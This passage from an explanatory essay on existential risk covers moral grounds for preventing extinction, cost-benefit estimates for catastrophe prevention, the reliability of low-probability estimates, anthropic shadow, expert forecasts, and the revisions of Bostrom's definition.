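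It is also unclear what would count as losing humanity. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the meaning of the word in these debates, observes that people often use it for something more than all living humans, and that Frick leaves open what its survival consists in. If our descendants turned themselves into digital minds, Bostrom's definition could count that as a success, while someone who wanted to preserve humanity might think that it had ended. The definition could also count a billion peaceful years without much new technology as a failure, even if that person thought humanity had survived. Frick's argument supports preventing extinction much more clearly than preventing the other outcomes that Bostrom called existential.

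The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from what people care about in their own lives. He asks us to imagine that we will live to old age but know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after our death. We won't cause anyone's early death or be there to see the destruction. Even so, much of what we do might seem pointless, especially work such as cancer research that depends on future people to finish or use it. Scheffler concludes, in a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that "the survival of humanity matters to us more" than we tend to suppose, and our own survival less.

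This gives people today a reason to care about a future they won't see, without adding up the happiness in it. But it is a claim about psychology, and some people might go on painting or gardening contentedly. The reason is also much stronger for the next few generations than for the next billion years. Few of us feel that our work is futile because the sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. The philosopher Toby Handfield reaches a related conclusion, that the main reasons to prolong the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He even expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually.

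EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* lists five moral grounds that Ord offers in *The Precipice*:

| Ground | Why an existential catastrophe would be bad |
|---|---|
| The future | Later generations would lose everything they could have had |
| The present | People now alive would die or suffer |
| The past | We would break faith with the generations whose work we inherited |
| Civilisational virtue | Neglecting the danger shows a lack of patience, prudence and wisdom |
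| Cosmic significance | We may be the only intelligent life in the universe |

People with very different moral views can find a reason on the list to care about existential risk, but the reasons justify different amounts of effort. Only the appeal to the future gets stronger as the number of people who could live in it grows. The appeal to virtue seems to depend on the others, since ignoring a danger is imprudent only if there is something worth protecting. The cosmic argument depends on whether other planets are inhabited, which nobody knows. Kant could not have used it, since he would have bet everything he owned that some are. EA Forum adds that, on some moral views, reducing existential risk might be good but not a priority, if other problems are as serious and easier to solve.

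### What would present lives alone justify?

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue for government spending on catastrophe prevention without counting future generations, and their main calculation includes only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They consider a package of measures that the US government could fund, including vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, AI safety research, and steps to reduce the risk of nuclear war. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the probability of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

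A catastrophe on that scale would kill at least five in every nine people. The package therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which across the population comes to:

0.00055 × 330 million people = 181,500 lives

US agencies value such reductions by studying how much people will pay, or what wages they will give up, to avoid small risks of death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million for each life saved on average, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that all of it arrives at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year:

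$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the benefits to them alone justify the package's cost. The authors think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

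The calculation uses cautious assumptions, but the reduction in risk is a judgement. In the conservative version, the package's benefits match its cost if it makes a catastrophe about 0.06 percentage points less likely. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk for the decade at about 1.85%, mainly on the basis of Ord's estimates, so the package would need to remove about a thirtieth of that risk. If the real risk is ten times lower, the package would need to remove about a third of it, which is a much bolder claim.

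This case assigns no value to future centuries, so Thorstad's argument doesn't affect it. It also justifies much more than governments were spending. The package costs about $40 billion a year, compared with the roughly $3 billion that the United States spent on biosecurity in 2019. But on the conservative assumptions, cost-benefit analysis would not justify the United States paying $1 trillion to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, though a group of countries could reasonably share the bill.

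The longtermist calculation has no comparable limit. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, cutting existential risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth ten trillion lives. At $7 million per life, that is $70 million trillion, hundreds of thousands of times what the world economy produces in a year. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government acting on this reasoning would have to cut pensions, medical care and much else for tiny reductions in risk, and would soon lose its citizens' support. Longtermists can accept moral limits on what a government may demand of people, but then the budget depends on those limits rather than on the number of future lives.

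Shulman and Thornley think the more modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because it would already fund the most effective measures and each further one would achieve less. Suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of escaping control this decade, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories might halve the chance of an escape, which would cut the total to 0.5%. Better monitoring might then halve the chance that an escape becomes a catastrophe, but that would remove only another 0.25 percentage points. This example shows why returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to make the two policies nearly equal.

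The policies differ most clearly on refuges, where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Refuges would save few people now alive, so they fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to persuade other citizens that refuges are worth paying for. They argue that the government should then count what citizens are willing to pay as a benefit, and fund refuges to match. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending up to $1.65 billion a year. They cite a survey in which 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The proportion rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they told people to suppose that future life would be much better than life now.

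## What did the early researchers study and estimate?

Bostrom's 2002 paper reached mainly transhumanist readers. Over the next twelve years, writers with more conventional careers took up the subject, using methods from physics, economics and psychology. They kept returning to the fear that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. Few of them thought this likely, but physicists had published calculations of the risk, which made it a useful test case for reasoning about a disaster that has never happened.

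### Putting a price on extinction

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He thought our present civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to the end of the twenty-first century. He worried particularly that a few people, or even one, might soon do great harm with biotechnology, through malice or by mistake. He bet $1,000 that bioterror or a biological accident would kill a million people by 2020. The book gave the subject a respectability that a paper in a transhumanist journal could not. Rees became president of the Royal Society two years later.

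The American judge Richard Posner, known for applying economics to law, asked in *Catastrophe* (2004) how governments should weigh such dangers. One of his examples was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Critics feared that it might produce strangelets, clumps of a hypothetical form of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. Posner valued the extinction of humanity at $600 trillion, or about $100,000 for each person then alive, and supposed that the collider had a one in ten million chance of causing it each year:

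$600 trillion × 10⁻⁷ = $60 million a year

That sum is substantial compared with the cost of running a collider, so even a very remote danger could affect whether the machine was worth operating. But the one-in-ten-million figure was only an assumption. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that an influential physics paper had put the risk below two in a billion a year. With that figure, the expected cost is at most $1.2 million a year, and the danger has little effect on whether the collider is worth operating.

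Jason Matheny, who later became head of the RAND Corporation, estimated in 2007 what it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction. He imagined a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids, which would halve the risk of extinction from an impact over the next century. He put that risk at one in a million. Without an impact, he supposed, ten billion people at a time would live on for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. The system would therefore save:

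½ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁰ people × 1.6 million years = 8 billion life-years

$20 billion ÷ 8 billion life-years = $2.50 per life-year

Health services in rich countries often pay tens of thousands of dollars to extend a patient's life by a year. Matheny gave his estimate in dollars per year of life, a unit health economists already used, so a donor could compare asteroid defence with a vaccine. Bostrom's figures in *Astronomical Waste* were too large for this kind of comparison.

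Nearly all of that value comes from the 1.6 million years, so Matheny's estimate is open to Thorstad's objection that other dangers may end humanity first. If we count only the ten billion people alive when the asteroid would strike, the system saves 5,000 lives on average, at $4 million each. That is still below the figure of $7 million per life that Shulman and Thornley took from the US Department of Transportation, though malaria nets save lives for far less. A later report, Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, builds on Matheny's estimate and classifies asteroids by diameter, since size is the best guide to how much damage an asteroid would do.

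### A book of hazards

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) brought together 25 experts on dangers ranging from nuclear war to totalitarianism. They defined a global catastrophic risk as anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) call this the most widely cited and "perhaps vaguest" definition of the term. The vagueness was useful in practice, because a specialist in volcanoes could contribute a chapter without having any view about humanity's ultimate potential.

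After some general chapters, the book divides the risks by cause: nature (such as supervolcanoes and asteroids), unintended consequences (such as climate change and artificial intelligence), and hostile acts (such as nuclear war and biological weapons). This let each contributor write about the hazard they knew, but critics later objected to studying hazards one at a time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote two of the chapters. The first applies research on psychological biases to judgements about catastrophe. In one experiment he describes, from 1982, a group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group gave the higher figure, although a break following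 an invasion can't be more probable than a break for any reason. Adding detail makes a story more convincing even though it makes the story less likely to be true. People who vividly imagine a route to extinction may therefore overestimate its probability, while people who can't imagine one may underestimate the total risk from routes nobody has thought of.

Another bias is that people respond weakly to differences in scale. People in one study said they would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds and only $88 to save 200,000. Yudkowsky thought something similar happens with human deaths, and that people who would never hurt a child can discuss the end of humanity as if it were fiction.

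His second chapter is about artificial intelligence, which he considered both a danger and a possible protection against other dangers. He warned readers against assuming that an advanced machine would share human motives, good or bad. "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you," he wrote, but it could use the atoms in your body for something else. He also thought that a machine able to improve its own design might become far more capable very quickly, so people would have to get its goals right beforehand. Bostrom had described a badly programmed superintelligence in a few paragraphs in 2002, and Yudkowsky gave the idea a full chapter in a book from a leading academic press.

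### When the calculation may be wrong

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which is more powerful than the machine at Brookhaven, prompted fears that it would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking in Oxford, put the probability of a disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. A risk that small could be ignored, but Ord and colleagues ask how sure anyone can be that the reasoning behind such an estimate is right.

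Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. This is really the probability if the report's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the argument is sound, and let P(X | A) stand for the probability of X if A is true. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is:

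10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

So the best estimate is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that probability comes from the chance that the report is wrong. If the report's figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰, the best estimate would still be about one in a million.

Scientific arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

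They distinguish three places where an argument can fail:

| What fails | Example |
|---|---|
| The theory | Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it |
| The model | The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test ignored the reactions of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted |
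| The calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric |

Castle Bravo is especially relevant because its designers were expert physicists who knew that lives were at stake. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

The figure of two in a billion for the Brookhaven collider comes from a physics paper whose argument has about 30 steps. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the paper reports. The safety case did contain a flaw, which Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years.

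There are several objections to this reasoning. If we are uncertain, the true risk could as easily be lower than the report says. But when the reported figure is one in a billion there is almost no room below it, so a mistake is much more likely to mean that the risk is higher. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, with no plausible mechanism on either side, keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. Their own argument might be flawed too. Even if there is only a 10% chance that they are right to revise one in a billion to one in a million, the result is:

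0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

That is still a hundred times the report's figure.

The argument is weakest on the probability of catastrophe if the report is wrong, which nobody knows how to estimate. The example sets it at one in a thousand. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, so the risk of that would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety report has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the collider is acceptable only if the chance of disaster given a flaw is below 0.15%. They think it would be "overly bold" to assume this without further argument.

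That seems too pessimistic. A flaw in an argument that something is safe rarely means that it is dangerous. After correcting the flaw in the Brookhaven argument, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original estimate. An estimate of a small probability can also be trustworthy when people have tested the model many times. Lotteries would go bankrupt if nobody could correctly calculate chances below one in a million, a point that Ord and colleagues credit to Yudkowsky.

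They advise using several independent arguments, so that if one fails, the others still hold. They praise a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, by Mangano and Steven Giddings, for doing this. Mangano and Giddings argue that any black hole would evaporate. If that is wrong, they argue that a stable one would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made many like it without harming the Earth. If that is wrong too, a black hole able to destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

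The possibility of error matters mainly when the estimated risk is small. Allowing for it might raise an estimate of 10% to only 10.001%, but the same increase would double an estimate of 0.001%.

### Can survivors learn from surviving?

In 1983, Rees and the astrophysicist Piet Hut argued that accelerator experiments must be safe because cosmic rays constantly cause more violent collisions when they strike the Earth, the Moon and other bodies, all of which still exist. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in this argument. Rees and Hut had not accounted for a point Bostrom made in 2002, that only people on planets lucky enough to survive can observe that their planet still exists.

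Scientists estimate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by looking at how often such events have happened in the past. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this method systematically underestimates the risk of any catastrophe that would have prevented observers from existing. The "shadow" in the title refers to the histories that nobody could have lived to see.

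Imagine 1,000 planets with life. In a certain period, each has a 50% chance of an enormous eruption, and each eruption has an 80% chance of ending all life there. Eruptions occur on 500 planets and sterilise 400 of them. That leaves 600 planets with life, of which 100 have had an eruption. The survivors who study their own geology will therefore find an eruption in only one case out of six, or 17%, when the true rate was 50%. In general, if the chance of an eruption is *P* and the chance that life survives one is *Q*, the proportion of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is:

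*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

The deadlier the event, the more this proportion differs from *P*. If nobody could survive an eruption, anyone alive would never find one in their past, however dangerous their planet was. For such events, the paper concludes, people "should have no confidence" in estimates based on history.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors' records contain too few eruptions but denies that this makes the usual estimates too low. The reason is that survival is itself evidence. To see how this works, suppose you don't know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 50% or 10%, and an eruption ends all life 80% of the time, as before. The possible results of one period are:

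| Result | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| An eruption that life survives | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| An eruption that ends all life | 0.40 | 0.08 |

You look at the rocks and find no eruption. If you take your survival for granted, you will ignore the bottom row. A surviving planet has an 83% chance of no eruption if the rate is high (0.50 ÷ 0.60) and a 98% chance if it is low (0.90 ÷ 0.92), so you learn very little from finding none. But survival was also more likely if the rate was low, by 0.92 to 0.60. When you include that, the evidence favours the low rate by 0.90 to 0.50, the same as if an eruption could not have killed you.

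The difference grows with time. After ten quiet periods, someone who counts survival as evidence should multiply the odds in favour of the low rate by more than 350, compared with about five for someone who takes survival for granted.

To support this, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a distance and was never in danger. Jill knows about the same eruptions as Jack, who lives on Earth, and she can obviously use the Earth's survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. It would be strange if Jack, with the same evidence, had to conclude otherwise. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on an online forum, likewise concludes that the ordinary method is "probably ok after all", though its writer admits that many clever people disagree.

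The example of Jill is persuasive, but it doesn't fully settle the question. With enough planets, some were bound to survive, and only their inhabitants would be there to ask. Philosophers who debate the doomsday argument also disagree about whether your own existence should count as evidence. The answer matters less than it may seem, because astronomers can count asteroids directly, and human history is much too short for us to learn from it how dangerous new technologies are.

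### Estimates from 1% to 50%

For those technologies, researchers have had to rely on judgement. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at a conference in Oxford that July to guess the chances of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from all causes was 19%. Participants put nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI highest, at 5% each, followed by all wars at 4% and an engineered pandemic at 2%. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, wrote that estimates of 10–20% for the century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but that such estimates depended heavily on subjective judgement.

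In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the risk from AI at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each. Nanotechnology, which Bostrom had ranked first in 2002, did not have its own entry in Ord's list.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more careful method in 2022 by running a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. The participants spent months making forecasts and trying to change each other's minds. The following year, the research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about the danger from AI alone.

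| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | 50% or more | One scientist's judgement |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 19% | Median of an informal survey |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Existential catastrophe | This century | 10–20% | Typical range of earlier estimates |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | Next 100 years | About 17% | One philosopher's judgement of each risk |
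| Tournament experts, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 6% | Median after debate |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | To 2100 | 1% | Median after debate |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or equally permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI | No time limit | 5% | Median of a survey |

The highest and lowest figures are compatible, because civilisation could have a 50% chance of collapsing and humanity only a 1% chance of dying out if survivors nearly always rebuilt. Ord's one in six includes collapses without recovery and permanent tyrannies, which the tournament's extinction question left out. Tournament participants also estimated the chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. Experts put it at 20% and superforecasters at 9%, so the tournament's estimates range from 1% to 20% depending on the group and the question.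 Leslie's 30% or 40% covered five centuries, and Bostrom's 25% had no time limit.

Different definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, though. The experts and superforecasters answered the same question about the same period, and their estimates still differed by a factor of six after they had heard each other's arguments for months.

The 2008 figures are the least reliable. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most. Sandberg and Bostrom say their results should "be taken with a grain of salt", partly because they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to judge something more likely after seeing a list of the ways it could happen.

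Ord shows more of his reasoning, but his numbers are still one person's judgement. The tournament has the best design of these, but superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody knows whether their skill extends to 2100. Participants also can't be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded them partly for predicting what others would say. AI reached a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, years earlier than both the superforecasters and the experts had expected. This is a reason to be cautious about the superforecasters' figure for extinction caused by AI, which was only about 0.4%, compared with the experts' 3%.

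The early forecasts have had one partial test. The 2008 participants put the chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people at 60%, and Rees had bet that an accident or attack would kill as many. Covid-19 killed more than a million people in 2020, but its origin is disputed, so we can't say which forecast came true.

Jehn and colleagues cite two reviews of the methods behind such numbers, which found that some methods are clearly better than others and that existential risk researchers often use the flawed ones. The sources agree more about the order of the risks than about their size. In the 2008 survey, an engineered pandemic was 40 times as likely as a natural one to cause extinction, and in Ord's table the ratio is more than 300. This agreement gives a funder some help in deciding between pathogens and asteroids, but not in judging whether the total risk is 1% or 17%.

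### Were there more papers about dung beetles?

In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risk, but he gave no figures. By 2013 he had figures for a similar comparison. According to *Endgame Philosophy*, he searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and found about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction*, checked the claim with Google Scholar in February 2019. Counting only work since 2018, it found:

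| Search | Results |
|---|---|
| Dung beetles | 1,830 |
| Human extinction | 449 |
| Human extinction, existential risk or global catastrophic risk | 940 |
| The same, with supervolcanoes, asteroid detection and dangerous gamma-ray bursts | 1,180 |

Excluding bare citations reduced the number of dung beetle results to 1,080, slightly fewer than the search with the longest list of risks returned. But in a sample the writer read, all the beetle papers were about beetles, while many of the others had nothing to do with human extinction. So the claim seems to have been true, at least for papers that used these terms. But the comparison is a poor measure of neglect, because governments probably spend much more on preventing human extinction than on dung beetles, and a scientist can study nuclear winter for years without writing "existential risk".

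Jehn and colleagues have made the most thorough count of the field's research. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for every document that mentioned "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437. Some use "existential risk" in an unrelated sense, such as a danger to a patient's life, so the review covers 1,105. The number published each year rose from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though it fell in 2020, perhaps because researchers turned to Covid-19.

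To map the field, they treated two documents as similar if they cited many of the same works. This produced ten relevant groups, with AI the largest and climate change close behind. By their measures, the most prominent works are *Global Catastrophic Risks*, *The Precipice* and Bostrom's 2002 paper. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of AI, has more citations than any of them. Writers in most of the newer specialities still cite the founding texts, probably for their definitions.

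The field is also narrow. Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications, and about 75% of the authors are men, judging by their first names. A few people wrote most of the work on the field's foundations and on feeding the world after a disaster. Several of the reviewers work at the institutes that publish much of this research, but they have published their data and openly acknowledge these imbalances. Nuclear war, the subject of most of the earlier writing on human extinction, has no group of its own.

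## How has the definition been revised?

Humanity can't last forever, because the universe will eventually be unable to support life. Bostrom's 2002 definition didn't account for this. Under a literal reading, even an ending after trillions of good years would be an existential disaster, because it would still "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life."

Bostrom was already working on a better scheme in *The concept of existential risk* (2011), and he published it in his 2013 paper. He now defined an existential risk as a threat of either "premature extinction" for intelligent life that began on Earth or a drastic, lasting loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The word "premature" excludes extinction at the end of the universe. "Desirable" specifies which potential matters, since humanity also has the potential to do terrible things. Later philosophers kept the basic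 idea but changed how to measure the loss. The difference is clearest when a good future is unlikely but still possible.

### A finer grid and four new classes

In the 2002 grid, an existential risk was global in scope and terminal in intensity, so a disaster that ruined the lives of everyone now alive but left their great-grandchildren unharmed would fall in the same box as extinction. Bostrom's 2008 version, which Torres (2015) discusses in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, changed the scope to "transgenerational".

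In 2013 Bostrom distinguished trans-generational risks, which affect many generations, from pan-generational ones, which affect all or almost all future generations. He also replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which describes a disaster that causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. If a pollutant ruined people's lives for 500 years and then broke down, the harm would be crushing and trans-generational, but not existential.

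The four classes changed too:

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches technological maturity, but in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Shriek |
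| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then loses them permanently | Whimper |

Technological maturity replaces the "posthumanity" of the 2002 classes. It means having capabilities that allow close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Bostrom expects that a mature civilisation could settle space, alter human biology and build digital minds, but it only has to be able to develop the technology easily and quickly if it chooses to. This makes the measure easier for an opponent of transhumanism to accept, because people could reach maturity and remain human. But a billion peaceful years with roughly today's technology would still be an existential catastrophe, of a kind Bostrom now calls "plateauing".

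The new classes also cover cases that the old ones handled badly. A bang had to be fairly sudden, so there was no obvious place for a species that dwindled over several centuries. Any premature extinction now belongs in the first of the new classes, however long it takes. Bostrom also moved competition among digital minds, his main example of a whimper, to flawed realisation. He reasoned that a civilisation might start well but be bound to decay because of the way it reached maturity. Flawed realisation also includes a future in which unconscious machines replace people, so that nobody is left to enjoy the enormous wealth that remains.

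Permanent stagnation can be a plateau, a collapse without recovery, or an endless cycle of collapse and recovery. Bostrom thinks anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why the survivors would never rebuild. In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord considers recovery likely, partly because survivors could salvage materials such as old railway tracks instead of smelting iron from scratch. An endless cycle is also hard to sustain. If each round had a 10% chance of breaking the cycle, the cycle would have only about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty rounds.

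Bostrom included subsequent ruination mainly for completeness, since people today can do little about it beyond helping humanity reach technological maturity in good condition. He thinks the risk may be very low by then, because humanity would have many space colonies, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advice. This is a version of the time of perils hypothesis, in which humanity becomes safe once it reaches technological maturity. Bostrom's reasons make it plausible that the risk would fall, but he doesn't estimate how far, and Thorstad's calculations depend heavily on how far it falls.

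### Whose extinction, and must it be bad?

As in 2002, Bostrom is concerned with all Earth-originating intelligent life, not only *Homo sapiens*. He now calls this "humanity", and explains that "intelligent" means able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that this life should be sentient, because a world of clever machines that felt nothing would lack much of what makes humans matter. She allows an exception for unfeeling machines that later created large numbers of happy beings.

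Ord focuses on humanity because no other known creatures are "responsive to moral reasons and moral argument" (quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*), not because he thinks that only humans matter. If humans disappeared, nobody would be left to protect animals or work out what is right. Ord would count any new moral agents that humanity created as part of humanity.

*Are existential risks just about humanity* also considers defining an existential catastrophe as the loss of potential for value in the whole universe, but rejects this. One difficulty is that a flourishing alien civilisation in a distant galaxy could preserve much of that potential after everyone on Earth had died. Greaves argues that our extinction should still count as an existential catastrophe even if such aliens exist.

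Bostrom counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even though some would be "relatively benign" on certain theories of value. An existential catastrophe might even be beneficial, if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. Calling a beneficial event a catastrophe sounds odd, but this definition lets people who disagree about whether human life is good on the whole still agree on whether humanity has died out too early.

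### Expected value and existential hope

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, tested the definitions on two imaginary dictatorships. In the first, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies.

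Suppose a regime takes power and humanity loses nearly everything, and long afterwards an eruption drives humanity extinct. If an existential catastrophe just means extinction, the eruption is the catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, the catastrophe is the takeover, which seems right.

In the other example, there is a slight chance that people will escape from the regime. If the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the kind of event people want to avoid. If it is one, and people later escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent as the term implies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to treating potential as something humanity either has or has lost. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value".

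This definition has a consequence for the first regime that they don't discuss. Suppose humanity's future was worth 1,000 units on average before the takeover and 1 unit afterwards. The takeover destroys 99.9% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe. The eruption destroys all of the remaining value, so it is also an existential catastrophe if the definition is taken literally, although it does only about a thousandth as much damage. If life under the regime was worse than no life at all, the eruption made the outcome better.

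Defining catastrophes by expected value also lets us define their opposite. If people escape from a regime that seemed almost certain to last, the expected value of the future rises enormously. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". Their main past example is the origin of life on Earth. If there is a Great Filter, getting through it would be another example.

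Greaves points out that, in practice, the same work often both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity settles space and 10 if it never does, and each is equally likely. The expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would remove 45, so any project that makes success more likely both reduces the risk and increases the hope. The risk and the hope differ greatly in size when one outcome is already close to certain. If settlement has a 99% probability, the expected value is 99.1, so success would add only 0.9 while failure would remove 89.1.

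### Ord's shorter definition

Five years later, Ord brought potential back into the definition, describing an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Existential catastrophe* follows this wording closely.

By potential, Ord means the whole set of futures still open to humanity, including those that depend on things nobody has invented yet. He reasons that once a future has closed, it can't open again, so any loss of potential is permanent and the definition doesn't need to say so. (In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, he nevertheless writes of "irrevocably destroying" it.)

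In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) also replaced Bostrom's classes with three simpler kinds of permanent outcome: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives in a terrible form. Readers can understand these without knowing what technological maturity is, which probably made them more suitable for a popular book.

According to Convergence Analysis, Ord deliberately left open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential. Greaves argues that it is hard to fill this gap without returning to expected value. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, then a dictatorship that humanity has a 1% chance of escaping hasn't reduced it, because the best future is still possible. Taken literally, potential so defined may never fall, since even after extinction an extremely unlikely accident of physics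 could put humanity back together.

Potential could instead mean the value to expect if humanity always acted as well as possible. Greaves thinks this is no better, since many existential catastrophes, such as a permanent dictatorship, are disastrous precisely because people won't act well. The only version she finds satisfactory accounts for how probable each future is, which makes losing potential the same as losing expected value.

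### Losing a 1% chance

Greaves also asks whether to judge a catastrophe by what actually happens (*ex post*) or by what people could have expected (*ex ante*). An event is an existential catastrophe *ex post* if it in fact causes the loss of most of the future's value. By that standard, nobody could be certain that a new dictatorship was an existential catastrophe, because it might still fall.

Trivial acts could also qualify as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across the road slightly changes the timing of other events, and so changes who is later conceived. One of those people might found a permanent tyranny a century from now. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help an existential catastrophe, but not obviously wrong, because nobody could have predicted the result and people still have no reason to stop helping pedestrians.

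The definitions disagree most clearly about a civilisation that has only a 1% chance of a vast future and then loses it. Suppose that humanity is certain of a future worth a million units until a dictatorship takes over. The regime has a 1% chance of falling, which would restore the vast future. Otherwise the future is worth only 100 units. The expected value after the takeover is:

0.01 × 1,000,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 10,099

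Later the regime perfects its surveillance and the 1% chance disappears, leaving 100 units. Each event destroys about 99% of the expected value that existed just before it. Extinction is worth zero here, and neither event causes it. The definitions give these answers:

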